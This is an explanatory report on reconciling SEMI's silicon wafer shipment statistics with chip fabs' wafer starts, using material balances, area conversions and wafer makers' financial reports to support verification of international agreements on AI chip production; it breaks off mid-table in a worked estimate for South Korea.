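# Reconciling silicon wafer shipment statistics with chip fab wafer starts

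## What are wafer shipments and wafer starts, and how are they related?

A silicon wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon crystal on which manufacturers build most computer chips. Specialised wafer makers grow the crystal, saw it into slices, polish them and sell them blank to chipmakers. Chipmakers then build circuitry on the wafers, one layer at a time, in fabrication plants, or fabs.

A *wafer shipment*, or delivery, is a blank wafer that a wafer maker sends to a customer. A *wafer start* is a blank wafer that enters a fab's production line (wafer makers also call it a wafer input). The industry association SEMI publishes worldwide shipments every quarter. Few chipmakers publish their starts, although starts are the better guide to how much a fab is producing. The two counts differ because fabs keep a stock of blank wafers, which grows or shrinks as shipments run ahead of or behind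 starts.

### From the wafer maker to the finished chip

Wafers come in several diameters, and the largest in volume use, 300mm, is used for advanced processors and memory chips. A big chipmaker buys its wafers from several suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, listed five major suppliers of raw wafers, without naming them, in its annual report for 2025. All of them must pass its quality certification, and it buys from several so that a problem at one does not stop its fabs. Any single wafer maker's records therefore show only part of the wafers delivered to a big chipmaker.

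SEMI counts a wafer when the wafer maker ships it to the end user, according to the notes to SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Shipment Statistics*. The count is the same whether the customer puts the wafer into production within days or stores it for half a year. A stored wafer is part of *customer inventory*, the blank wafers that chipmakers have received but not yet started.

A wafer start occurs when the fab releases a wafer into the line as part of a lot, a batch that moves through the plant together. The wafer is then work in progress and can go through up to 1,400 process steps, according to a 2021 article by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, that EMSNow reposted. At the end of the line, the wafer carries a grid of finished circuits and counts as *finished-wafer output*. A saw then cuts it into individual chips, or dies. Some wafers hold thousands of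 chips and others a few dozen, according to ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. Packaging completes the product by mounting the die on a small board and connecting it to outside circuitry.

Chipmakers also use the phrase "wafer shipment", but with a different meaning from SEMI's. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists wafer shipments of 3.96 million for the last quarter of 2025 and 15.0 million for the whole year. Those are processed wafers that TSMC sent to its customers, whereas SEMI counts blank wafers.

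The unit "wafer starts per month" can also mislead, because it usually measures capacity rather than the number of wafers actually started. The OECD's *The chip landscape* defines it as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month. This is only an upper limit, so a fab with a capacity of 50,000 starts a month may be starting 30,000. Starts also varied more than capacity in figures from the research firm IC Insights, published by Electronics Media. Actual starts fell 4.7% in 2019 and rose 19.0% in 2021, while capacity grew by between 4.0% and 8.5% a year over roughly the same period. The OECD's capacity figures rest largely on estimates by commercial data providers, and the OECD warns that they probably understate China's capacity.

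### Why a treaty verifier would want to know the starts

Several groups have proposed international agreements to restrain the most powerful AI systems by controlling the chips those systems need. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would set up monitoring of AI chip plants and key production inputs. Monitoring would begin at fabrication and cover both logic chips, which do the computing, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors rely on. Plants that monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

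Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that verifiers should track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers, which may be hard to detect, because the supply chain is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for such agreements and found that six included some form of chip production tracking, but only three included fab inspections. Their list of measures has no separate heading for blank wafers.

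An inspector inside a fab could count wafer starts, but someone outside has to infer them. Purchases of blank wafers are useful evidence because a fab that under-reports its output still has to buy its silicon, and the seller, often a company in another country, keeps its own record of every sale. Koopmanschap and Barten judge a completely hidden fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because such plants are so large and complex, though they expect hiding one to become easier if an agreement has to cover smaller quantities of computing power. For now, wafer records are therefore more likely to be used to check what a known fab declares than to find a hidden one.

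### The identity that links them

The link between deliveries and starts is a *material balance*, the kind of account a warehouse keeps for any physical good. Whatever was in the store at the beginning of a period, plus whatever came in, must equal what went out plus what is left. Rearranged to give the starts, it reads:

**starts = deliveries + opening stock − closing stock − wafers put to other uses**

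All five quantities have to refer to the same period and the same boundary, whether that is one fab, one company or one country. *Deliveries* are the blank wafers that arrive inside the boundary during the period. *Opening stock* and *closing stock* are the customer inventory on the first and last day. *Other uses* cover blanks that leave stock without becoming product wafers, through breakage, resale, return to the supplier or use in testing. Fabs use test wafers to try out machines and monitor wafers to check a running process. They can have both kinds stripped and repolished for reuse, so a reclaimed wafer must not be counted as a new delivery.

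The identity doesn't depend on behaviour. It would hold for a well-run fab, a chaotic one, or a government that was cheating. But an outsider usually sees only deliveries, one of the four terms on the right-hand side, and has to guess the other three.

An invented example shows how far off the guess can be. Suppose a company's deliveries go up from one quarter to the next while demand for its chips is weakening:

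| Wafers | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| Deliveries | 300,000 | 330,000 |
| Other uses | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Closing stock | 170,000 | 230,000 |
| **Starts** | **315,000** | **255,000** |

Starts fall by 19% from the first quarter to the second, even though deliveries rise by 10%, because the company drew 30,000 wafers from stock in the first quarter and added 60,000 in the second. An analyst with only the delivery figures would conclude that production was speeding up. The slowdown is visible in the stock figures, most clearly in *months of inventory*, the closing stock divided by the starts per month, which rises from 1.6 to 2.7.

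A company might accept wafers it does not need for ordinary reasons. It may have ordered them before demand fell, fear a shortage, or have a take-or-pay contract that requires it to pay even if it refuses them. A government preparing to break an agreement would also have reason to build a large stockpile, since a fab with a year's supply of blank wafers can keep running after deliveries stop.

Changes in wafer inventory matter less over longer periods. If inventory grows by one month's normal use, the increase equals a third of normal starts over a quarter, which is enough to hide most real changes in production. It equals a twelfth over a year and about 3% over three years. Provided the other uses of wafers stay small, shipments are therefore a much better guide to average starts over several years than to starts in any one quarter, though a verifier would most want to know about the most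 recent quarter.

### Turning square inches into wafers

SEMI reports shipments by area, in millions of square inches (MSI), but the identity is easier to use with a count of wafers. Dividing the total area by the area of one wafer gives that count. A 300mm wafer is 11.81 inches across, so its area is π × (11.81 ÷ 2)², or about 109.6 square inches.

SEMI reported silicon wafer shipments of 3,756 million square inches (MSI) for the third quarter of 2026, 13.4% more than a year earlier, according to the trade outlet Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). Dividing that by 109.6 square inches, the area of a 300 mm wafer, gives the equivalent of about 34.3 million 300 mm wafers for the quarter, or 11.4 million a month.

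That is a count of 300mm equivalents. Actual shipments include smaller wafers, so the number of physical wafers is larger. A 200mm wafer has an area of 48.7 square inches, so it takes 2.25 of them to match the area of one 300mm wafer. If, for illustration, 200mm wafers had made up a fifth of the area and 300mm wafers the rest, the quarter's shipments would have been 27.4 million 300mm wafers and 15.4 million 200mm wafers, or nearly 43 million in all. Sources also use different equivalents. TSMC counts in 300mm (12-inch) equivalents and the OECD in 200mm (8-inch) equivalents, so comparing their figures without converting introduces an error of a factor of 2.25.

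The conversion makes figures from different sources comparable. For 2025, SEMI (2026) reported shipments of 12,973 MSI, equivalent to 118 million 300mm wafers. TSMC's 15.0 million finished wafers come to about 13% of that area. This percentage is only a rough guide to size, because some of the wafers TSMC finished in 2025 had arrived as blanks in 2024.

Shipments are harder to reconcile with capacity. The same 118 million wafers, including the smaller diameters, average 9.9 million a month. In *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025*, the research firm TechInsights projected that fabs could start more than 10 million wafers a month in 2025 on 300mm lines alone. Shipments of all sizes were therefore slightly below the projected capacity of the 300mm lines. Idle capacity is the most obvious explanation. Fabs may also have been using wafers from inventory or buying from wafer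 makers outside SEMI's count, but the totals alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

### The delay between a start and a finished wafer

Finished-wafer output, which companies such as TSMC publish, is an imperfect way around the problem because it trails wafer starts by the time a wafer spends in the line, called the *cycle time*. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), a paper on scheduling, defines cycle time in its glossary as the time from the release of a lot into the plant to the completion of its last step. This includes waiting for a free machine and moving between machines as well as processing, so cycle time can change even if the recipe doesn't.

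The Semiconductor Industry Association's article gives 2021 figures for cycle time of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The paper *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) repeats them as order-of-magnitude estimates and cautions that they do not measure how fabs perform in 2026. Taken at face value, they imply that an advanced wafer finished between October and December 2025 entered the line between mid-May and late September.

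Finished output has a material balance of its own:

**finished wafers = starts + opening work in progress − closing work in progress − wafers scrapped in the line**

The work in progress can be very large. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of four months has about 400,000 wafers in the line. If it halved its starts, it would keep finishing wafers at the old rate for roughly four months. The cut would appear in output figures only after that, and starts might have recovered by then.

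ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, estimates that final assembly and testing can add another four to eight weeks. Together with the 12 to 20 weeks in the fab, that makes 16 to 28 weeks from wafer start to finished chip, close to the Semiconductor Industry Association's own figure of up to 26. Under a yearly cap on AI chips like the one in the draft treaty, this delay would determine which year a wafer counts towards. Its chips would be finished in the following calendar year if the wafer was started after about 10 September with a 16-week delay, or after the middle of June with a 28-week delay.

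## What does SEMI's shipment series count?

SEMI publishes its worldwide total of silicon wafer shipments about a month after each quarter ends. It published the total for April to June 2026, 3,573 million square inches (MSI), on 29 July (SEMI, 2026). The total's usefulness to outsiders depends on who reports to SEMI, which wafers they report and how much detail SEMI publishes.

### Who supplies the figures

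SEMI collects the figures through a proprietary programme with members of its Silicon Manufacturers Group (SMG), a committee for companies that make silicon. The participating members are those that supply "prime" wafers, meaning new wafers good enough to build chips on.

Wafer makers send their numbers to an independent financial firm rather than to SEMI, according to SEMI's *Historical Silicon Wafer Shipment (MSI) Report (1995-2020)* (2025), the sales page for a file of older data. No agency or company, including SEMI, has access to an individual company's figures. This secrecy probably makes rival firms more willing to take part. But it also means that a government wanting to know how many wafers one supplier had sent to one country would have to ask the supplier. SEMI would also struggle to notice if a company misreported, since it cannot compare that company's return with its published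 accounts. The sales page doesn't mention an audit.

SEMI does not name the contributors in its releases either, and the sales page describes them only as top suppliers from around the world. The best clue is who chairs the group, because a company whose manager is chairman very likely contributes data. Lee Chungwei of the Taiwanese wafer maker GlobalWafers was chairman in April 2025. Ginji Yada of the Japanese wafer maker SUMCO was chairman in February and July 2026, and Evertiq names another SUMCO manager, Masatsugu Miura, as chairman in November. SUMCO and GlobalWafers are therefore almost certainly in the total, but the releases contain no such evidence for any other company.

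A membership list would not fully show whose wafers the series counts. The SMG is open to SEMI members that make polycrystalline silicon (the raw material), single crystals or wafers, so some members may have no finished wafers to report. Membership is also voluntary, and some wafer makers, perhaps including some in China, may not join. Their deliveries would be missing from a total that SEMI calls "worldwide", and SEMI's notes do not mention any estimate to make up for them. If a large producer joined and began reporting, the total would jump even if fabs received no more wafers, and an outsider without a list of contributors could mistake the jump for growth.

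### Which wafers are in the total

SEMI publishes a quarterly series and a yearly forecast, and their definitions differ slightly. The table combines the notes to the quarterly series with the notes to the 2020, 2024 and 2025 forecasts.

| Type of wafer | Quarterly series | Annual forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | Included | Included |
| Virgin test wafers | Included | Included (2020 note) |
| Epitaxial | Included | Included |
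| Non-polished | Included | Excluded |
| Reclaimed | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Solar | Excluded | Excluded |

Polished wafers have a mirror finish. Epitaxial wafers have an extra layer of crystal grown on top and are typically used for logic chips. Non-polished wafers are shipped without the mirror finish and go mostly into simpler devices. Virgin test wafers are test wafers that a fab buys new. SEMI does not publish virgin test wafers' share of the total, so an outsider cannot subtract them.

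The quarterly notes do not mention reclaimed wafers, but they specify *virgin* test wafers, which suggests that SEMI excludes reclaimed wafers from that series too. If so, the series suits the material balance, which does not count reclaimed wafers as new deliveries.

The total also contains a growing number of new wafers that do not become processors or memory. SEMI's *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments to Remain Soft in 2024* (2024) lists several uses in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that need additional wafers:

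- Carrier wafers support another wafer during processing, either temporarily or for good.
- Interposers are pieces of silicon with wiring on them, which connect a processor to the memory beside it.
- Some manufacturers divide a chip into several smaller ones, called chiplets.
- Some build memory cells and the logic that controls them on separate wafers.

A carrier wafer belongs under other uses in the material balance. An interposer wafer goes through a production line, so a fab could reasonably call it a wafer start, but it yields no processors. The last two practices change how much silicon goes into each finished product. Evertiq reported that bonding and advanced packaging were still supporting demand for 300mm polished wafers in the third quarter of 2026. Part of the growth in AI-related shipments is therefore silicon that surrounds or supports the AI chips, but SEMI does not publish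 how much.

### The missing breakdowns

SEMI publishes one number each quarter, the total area of wafers shipped. It does not break this total down by country, customer or chip type, and does not regularly break it down by diameter.

SEMI breaks down sales of chipmaking equipment by region, which it does not do for wafer shipments. SEMI's *Market Intelligence* (2026) page describes a monthly report on equipment sales that covers seven regions and more than 22 market segments, and SEMI also publishes quarterly results by region. Anyone can therefore follow how much equipment China's fabs are buying, but not how many blank wafers they receive. SEMI does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that the wafer industry has few large suppliers, and a regional table might let them work out each other's sales.

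The releases mention types of wafer, but usually without figures. In its results for 2025, SEMI credited the growth in shipments to epitaxial wafers for advanced logic and polished wafers for high-bandwidth memory. Even so, epitaxial area may not be a reliable measure of logic production, or polished area of memory production. In November 2025, a week after its annual forecast cited advanced epitaxial wafers as a source of growth, SEMI (2025) reported that the recovery was soft "particularly for epitaxial wafers". Both statements can be true if demand for epitaxial wafers was strong for the newest logic chips and weak for older products, in which case even a published epitaxial total would be a poor measure of AI processor production.

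The term "AI-related demand" is also imprecise. Miura, the SMG chairman, said in November 2026 that this demand had broadened beyond advanced logic and memory to power devices and photonics (components that handle light). An AI server needs power chips, but an agreement limiting AI processors might not include them.

SEMI also publishes the wafer makers' yearly revenue, but this doesn't make up for the lack of detail in the shipment series. Advanced wafers cost more, but average revenue per square inch depends on price changes as well as the mix of wafers. In 2025 revenue fell 1.2% to $11.4 billion while area rose 5.8%, so the average fell by nearly 7%, to about 88 cents per square inch, or $96 for the area of a 300mm wafer. This fall did not reflect a shift towards cheap wafers. SEMI described strong demand for advanced wafers and weak demand and prices in older applications, so price changes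 had outweighed the change in the mix.

### When small wafers hide what large ones are doing

The lack of figures by diameter matters because advanced logic and memory, including AI chips, use 300mm wafers. In the first quarter of 2025, total area shipped was 2,896 MSI, 2.2% more than a year earlier. Shipments of 300mm wafers grew nearly three times as fast, by 6%, while shipments of 200mm and smaller wafers declined, according to the SMG's chairman, Lee, quoted in SEMI (2025).

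How many extra 300mm wafers was that? The release does not give enough information to tell, because the answer depends on how much of the area was 300mm to begin with. If *s* is the 300mm share of area in the first quarter of 2024 and *g* is the growth rate of all the smaller sizes together, then

**6% × *s* + *g* × (1 − *s*) = 2.2%**

Lee said the smaller sizes declined, so *g* is negative and *s* must be above about 37%, which is a very loose limit. The table shows three possible shares, for illustration only.

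| Assumed 300mm share in early 2024 | Extra 300mm wafers in the quarter | Change in area of smaller wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.93 million | −3.5% |
| 70% | 1.09 million | −6.7% |
| 80% | 1.24 million | −13% |

In the middle row, an analyst who applied the headline growth of 2.2% to every wafer size would have estimated about 0.4 million extra 300mm wafers. The true increase would have been more than two and a half times that. If all the smaller wafers were 200mm, their number would have fallen by about 1.17 million, so the industry would have shipped slightly fewer wafers in total even though the area went up.

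The error can also go the other way. Total area in the third quarter of 2026 was 13.4% higher than a year before, which SEMI partly attributed to a recovery in industrial demand. Suppose again that 300mm wafers had made up 70% of the area a year earlier. The published total would then be consistent with 300mm shipments growing by 19% if shipments of smaller wafers did not change, or by only 10.5% if shipments of smaller wafers rose by 20%.

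Lee's remark shows that the SMG has at least some figures by diameter, but SEMI chooses not to publish them regularly.

### Why the annual forecast does not match

Each October SEMI publishes a forecast of wafer shipments for the current year and the next few. The forecast's totals do not quite match those of the quarterly series, which is a problem when plotting both on one chart.

In October 2026, SEMI forecast shipments of 14,420 MSI in 2026, up 11.8% from 2025, and 17,034 MSI in 2029, according to *SEMI 预测* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (IT Home). Dividing 14,420 by 1.118 gives an implied 2025 total of about 12,898 MSI, but SEMI's published total for that year is 12,973 MSI.

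The two previous forecasts also each imply a prior-year total lower than the sum of that year's four published quarters. SEMI (2025) forecast 12,824 MSI for 2025, up 5.4%, and the 2024 forecast was for 12,174 MSI, down 2%.

| Year | Sum of quarterly series (MSI) | Total implied by the next forecast (MSI) | Gap (MSI) | Gap as share of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,602 | about 12,420 | about 180 | 1.4% |
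| 2024 | 12,265 | 12,167 | 98 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 12,973 | 12,898 | 75 | 0.6% |

Rounding does not explain the gap. It matters most for 2023, because SEMI gave that year's fall only as 2%. A fall of 1.5% to 2.5% implies a total between about 12,360 and 12,490 MSI, still well below 12,602. For 2025, rounding could move the implied total by only about 10 MSI either way. There is also no sign that SEMI revised the quarterly figures. Its series still lists 2,896 MSI for the first quarter of 2025 and 3,313 MSI for the third, as first published.

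The difference in scope is a better explanation. The forecasts of 2024 and 2025 leave out non-polished wafers, which the quarterly series includes, so their totals should be slightly lower, and all three are. SEMI's *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments on Track for 2020 Recovery* (2020) also left out non-polished wafers, and it gave "actual" totals of 12,541 MSI for 2018 and 11,677 MSI for 2019 on that basis. SEMI was evidently keeping a separate record using the narrower definition.

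The forecasts' accuracy supports the same conclusion. In October 2024 SEMI forecast 12,174 MSI for that year. This is only 7 MSI above the 2024 total that the 2025 forecast implies (12,167), but 91 MSI below the total from the quarterly series. The forecast for 2025 appears to have missed by 149 MSI against the published total, but by about 74 MSI against the total that the 2026 forecast implies.

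This is good evidence but not proof. SEMI does not publish the area of non-polished wafers, so outsiders cannot check that it was 75 MSI in 2025. The text of the IT之家 report does not state which wafers the latest forecast covers, though it seems reasonable to assume that SEMI kept its earlier definition. The shrinking gap is also unexplained. Weak demand for older kinds of chip may have reduced shipments of non-polished wafers, but the 2023 figure is too rough for the trend to be reliable.

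A gap of 0.6% is trivial for most purposes, but it matters more when someone subtracts one series from the other. Shipments in the first three quarters of 2026 came to 10,604 MSI. Subtracting that from the forecast of 14,420 leaves 3,816 for the last quarter, a rise of 1.6% on the third. But if the forecast excludes non-polished wafers, the proper comparison applies its growth rate of 11.8% to the published total for 2025. That gives 14,504 MSI for the year and 3,900 for the last quarter, a rise of 3.8%, so the difference in definition more than doubles the predicted growth for the quarter.

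The same news report contains a larger error in converting area to wafers. It equates 14,420 MSI with 127.5 million 12-inch wafers, or 113.1 square inches each, which is the area of a disc exactly 12 inches across. A "12-inch" wafer is actually 300mm across, slightly less than 12 inches, so the correct figure is about 131.6 million. The error understates the year's total by 4 million wafers, or 3%, which is five times the effect of the difference in scope. It is therefore best to recalculate wafer counts in news reports from the original area.

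### What subscribers can buy

SEMI sells data beyond what it publishes for free, but the products it describes would leave most of these gaps unfilled. One is a spreadsheet of worldwide quarterly shipment totals from 1995 to 2020, which costs $1,300, or $850 for SEMI members. It provides a longer history of the same number, useful for studying past slumps, with no mention of regions or diameters.

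The equipment subscription does have regional detail. It includes the monthly report on equipment sales, an early report on North American sales and a twice-yearly forecast. These would help in judging where new capacity is likely to appear. Equipment purchases are a poor guide to current wafer use, though, because a fab may buy machines long before it needs them, and can run old ones at full capacity without buying new ones.

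SEMI's World Fab Forecast, a database of individual fabs and their capacity, comes closer to what a verifier needs. An analyst could combine it with the shipment series to make a rough estimate of one country's wafer deliveries. If the country had 20% of the world's 300mm capacity, the analyst might assign it 20% of the world's 300mm deliveries. But this assumes that the country's fabs are as busy as fabs elsewhere and hold proportionally the same stocks. The estimate therefore couldn't show whether the country's fabs were unusually active or idle, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

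SEMI and the research firm TechSearch International also sell a database of the plants that package and test finished chips. The 2026 edition covers more than 820 plants, of which more than 170 list AI and high-performance computing among their markets. An inspector could use it to choose which plants to visit. SEMI's description mentions locations, owners and capabilities, but not how many chips each plant handles.

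The gap in figures by diameter is probably the easiest to close, since the SMG already has some of them and would only need to agree to release them. Figures by country or customer would be harder to get. Wafer makers must know where they send their wafers, because they invoice for them, but SEMI does not disclose whether their reports to the financial firm include destinations.

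## What can wafer makers' financial reports add?

SEMI's total has no breakdown by country or customer, but some wafer makers publish part of that detail in their accounts. Investors want to know how much a company sold and where, how much it depends on a few customers, and how much inventory it holds. The accounts usually omit the number of wafers delivered, which is the figure a verifier wants most, so an outsider has to estimate it from revenue.

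Five companies meet roughly 75% of world demand for silicon wafers, according to the 2025 annual report of Siltronic (2026): Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, SK Siltron in South Korea and Siltronic in Germany. The rest comes from smaller makers, including Chinese ones whose deliveries may also be missing from SEMI's total. SUMCO's chairman, Mayuki Hashimoto, said in August 2025 that "the market statistics" did not include data for China, according to SUMCO's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He did not name the statistics, and he may have meant figures for chips rather than wafers.

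### What the companies disclose

Siltronic's and SUMCO's reports are the easiest to use because both companies sell little except silicon wafers. Shin-Etsu is a chemicals group that also makes PVC and many other materials, so its total revenue doesn't show its wafer sales. GlobalWafers publishes revenue every month, as Taiwan's listing rules require, which helps with timing but doesn't show how many wafers it sold. SK Siltron isn't listed on a stock exchange, so it has less reason to explain its sales publicly.

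The table compares Siltronic with SUMCO. SUMCO's revenue figure is from its annual filing with the Japanese authorities, *有価証券報告書* (2026), and its stock figure is from a results presentation, *2024年12月期 決算説明会* (2025). The figure for its largest customer's share is from Envalith's *SUMCO CORPORATION*, a profile on a company-data site.

| | Siltronic | SUMCO |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | €1,346.7 million (−4.7%) | ¥409.7 billion (+3.3%) |
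| Volume | Area sold "significantly" higher | Remarks by wafer diameter |
| Regional sales | Taiwan and mainland China 36%, South Korea 25%, other Asia 14%, Europe 12%, US 10% | US 7.5% (August 2025) |
| Large customers | About 25%, 19% and 13% | Sumitomo Corporation, 27% |
| Own finished and unfinished wafers | €127.1 million (end of 2025) | ¥54.7 billion (end of 2024) |
| The same stock in months of sales | 1.1 | 1.7 |

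SUMCO's remarks on wafer diameters partly fill a gap in SEMI's releases. In February 2025 SUMCO said the market's 300mm volumes had recovered until the third quarter of 2024 and then levelled off, while 200mm and smaller wafers stayed weak. Its own 300mm shipments reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). These remarks give the direction of change but not its size, since a record could be 1% or 20% above the last one.

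### Why revenue cannot simply be turned into wafers

The conversion itself is a single line:

**300mm equivalents = revenue ÷ (revenue per square inch × 109.6)**

Converting a wafer maker's revenue into area requires its revenue per square inch, which outsiders can't calculate unless the company discloses its volumes. An analyst can instead use the industry average from SEMI's annual totals, which was about $0.94 in 2022, $0.98 in 2023, $0.94 in 2024 and $0.88 in 2025. But that average changes from year to year and is known only after the year ends.

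SEMI publishes both revenue and area for the whole industry, so its figures can be used to test estimates of area from revenue. Converting each year's revenue at the previous year's average price per unit area would have given an estimate about 4% too high for 2023, 4% too low for 2024 and nearly 7% too low for 2025. The 2025 estimate would have shown area falling by 1.2%, when it actually rose by 5.8%. A single company's average price can differ from the industry's by much more than these errors.

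Price changes explain part of the movement. Wafer makers sell some wafers under long-term agreements and others at current market prices, called spot prices. SUMCO told analysts in August 2025 that customers were still paying the agreed prices but that spot prices had weakened, particularly for 200mm wafers. Two companies selling identical wafers could therefore have different average prices just because one sold a larger share under contract.

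The product mix also changes the average. Siltronic stopped making wafers of 150mm and below at its Burghausen plant during 2025, which caused roughly €22 million, or about a third, of that year's fall in revenue. The closure would not have affected fabs making advanced chips on 300mm wafers. Siltronic also sold a less favourable mix of the wafers it still made, partly because of high stocks of wafers for power chips.

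Currency affected Siltronic's reported sales more than either of these. The company invoices about 80% of its sales in dollars but reports in euros, and it estimates that each one-cent change in the exchange rate changes annual sales by around €10 million. The euro rose from an average of $1.08 in 2024 to $1.13 in 2025, which would have reduced sales by about €50 million. Total revenue fell by €66 million. The exchange rate and the closure therefore account for roughly the whole decline, so the extra area sold must have roughly offset the lower prices and weaker mix.

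The exchange rate had the opposite effect for SUMCO. Its revenue fell 6.9% in 2024, to ¥396.6 billion, but the yen had weakened from 139.8 to 151.1 per dollar, so each dollar of sales was worth more yen. Without the currency effect, the fall would have been about 14% if every sale had been in dollars. That is an upper limit, because SUMCO doesn't invoice everything in dollars. For a lower limit, SUMCO estimated that each one-yen change in the exchange rate changes its annual operating profit by about ¥1.1 billion. The effect on revenue should be at least as large, because some of its costs are also in dollars. The underlying fall was therefore between about 10% and 14%, compared with a 2.7% fall in the area shipped worldwide.

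The gap between revenue and wafer area shipped was even wider in early 2026. SUMCO's revenue for the first quarter was 1.0% lower than a year earlier, according to Envalith, while the area shipped worldwide was 13% higher. SUMCO's revenue then rose 12% in the second quarter, but its revenue for the half-year was only 4.7% higher than a year earlier (*半期報告書*, 2026). SUMCO may have lost market share, sold at lower prices or sold cheaper types of wafer, but revenue alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

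Similarly, *Siltronic raises sales outlook as 300 mm wafer demand stays strong* (Ergenay, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Siltronic expected its annual revenue to fall by a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, even though it had sold more wafer area than planned. Its third-quarter revenue was then 10.5% higher than its second-quarter revenue because of larger volumes, according to the analyst note *Siltronic AG* (2026). Evertiq reported that worldwide area rose by only 5.1% over the same period. Extrapolating from Siltronic to the whole industry would therefore have overestimated growth by half or more.

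### When a sale counts

SEMI counts a wafer on shipment, but a company records the sale when the customer gains control of it, which can be later. Siltronic decides the date from the delivery terms in each contract, considering who owns the wafers, who bears the risk of losing them and whether it has a right to payment. Wafers that leave the factory on the same day can therefore enter its revenue on different days, even in different quarters.

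In the second quarter of 2025, for example, SUMCO's sales were slightly above plan, at ¥102.9 billion, and Hashimoto attributed the excess to variation in when sea freight arrived. This suggests that SUMCO books at least some of its sales on arrival. A wafer still at sea at midnight on 30 June would then count as a second-quarter shipment for SEMI but as third-quarter revenue for SUMCO. SUMCO sells about ¥1.1 billion of wafers a day, so a late ship carrying three days' sales would push about 3% of the quarter's revenue into the next.

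Companies also reschedule deliveries, which has a larger effect. Siltronic's sales fell 8.7% to €300.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, partly because it had moved some deliveries into the fourth quarter (Siltronic, 2025). A weaker dollar and slightly lower prices also contributed. Sales rose 23.7% to €371.6 million in the fourth quarter. The average of the two quarters is €336 million, close to the second quarter's €329 million, so most of the apparent fall and rise came from the change in delivery dates. Because the wafers themselves shipped later, SEMI's series would have the same distortion.

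Hashimoto suspected something similar across the industry earlier that year. Shipments of 300mm wafers seemed to rebound in the second quarter of 2025, but he thought real demand was about the same as in the first. In his view, some companies with financial years ending in March, both suppliers and customers, had held back sales to start the new year strongly. This is an informed opinion, since he was judging competitors from outside.

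*Consignment* makes the date of sale even less certain. Under this arrangement, the wafer maker keeps a stock for a customer, usually at or near the fab, and invoices for the wafers later. At the end of 2025, Siltronic had recognised €13.8 million of revenue from such customers that it had not yet invoiced. This was about four days' sales, so the effect on its annual revenue was negligible. If another company's contracts left it in control of the wafers until the fab took them from the stock, its revenue would follow wafer starts more closely than deliveries.

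Consignment matters more when counting a fab's stock, because a fab could accurately report owning 50,000 blank wafers while its building held another 50,000 that belonged to a supplier. Customer inventory in the material balance should include every blank wafer inside the boundary, whoever owns it.

Wafer makers' own stocks consist of wafers not yet delivered, so they grow when a company produces more than it ships. Siltronic's finished wafers were worth €51.9 million at the end of 2025, about half a month's cost of sales. Their value had fallen by €4.6 million over the year, only 0.4% of the year's cost of sales, so Siltronic's deliveries must have been close to its output.

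SUMCO's published inventory figure combines finished wafers with work in progress. It rose by ¥2.7 billion during 2024, but SUMCO did not necessarily hold more wafers, because companies value stock at what it cost to make. Higher electricity bills or depreciation raise the value of the same number of wafers, and write-downs reduce it. Neither company's figure includes blank wafers that chipmakers have already received. SUMCO publishes separate estimates of those.

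### Where a sale counts

Siltronic divides its revenue "by customer location" without explaining which location it means. If an American chipmaker buys wafers for its fab in Ireland and asks for the bill to be sent to an office in Singapore, a wafer maker could reasonably assign the sale to any of the three countries.

Siltronic's other disclosures show that "customer location" cannot simply mean the customer's head office. The company named Intel, Samsung and TSMC, in alphabetical order, as its three largest customers in 2025. The smallest of the three accounted for 13% of sales, so Intel must have bought at least €175 million of wafers. But Siltronic's sales to the United States were only €138.8 million. Some of Intel's purchases must therefore appear under other countries, presumably including those where it has fabs, such as Ireland and Israel.

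That leaves the fab and the billing address, which are often in the same country but need not be. The company that records the sale can also be in a different country from the plant that made the wafer. Siltronic's German parent company bills customers in Europe and Taiwan, along with any others that ask to buy from it, and resells wafers made by its foreign subsidiaries. The German company can therefore record the sale of a wafer that travels from a plant in Singapore to a fab in Taiwan, while customs records would show no trade with Germany.

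SUMCO's 7.5% for the United States probably refers to where the wafers go, because Hashimoto gave it when asked about import tariffs. He added that American production covered 2.5% of total sales, leaving 5% exposed to the tariffs.

Wafers are even harder to trace when they are sold through trading houses, large Japanese firms that buy goods from manufacturers and sell them on. According to Envalith, Sumitomo Corporation, one of the biggest, accounted for ¥110.6 billion of SUMCO's revenue, which is 27.0% of the total in SUMCO's filing. Sumitomo doesn't turn those wafers into chips, so the fabs that do are missing from SUMCO's list of large customers. If SUMCO assigned the sales to Japan because Sumitomo is Japanese, up to a quarter of its business could also be listed under the wrong region. A verifier would need Sumitomo's sales records as well as SUMCO's.

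### A worked estimate for South Korea

South Korea is the only Asian country with its own line in Siltronic's regional sales, which makes it a favourable case for estimating the number of 300mm wafers sold from revenue. Siltronic sold €342.7 million of wafers there in 2025.

The sales were worth $387 million at $1.13 per euro, which represents 440 million square inches at the industry average price of $0.88 per square inch. The central estimate assumes that 300mm wafers made up 90% of that area and that fabs in South Korea received 95% of it. That leaves 376 million square inches, or 3.4 million wafers. The low column uses less generous assumptions, and the high column more generous ones. Only the exchange rate and the central column's average price are published figures, and the other assumptions are judgements.

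| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
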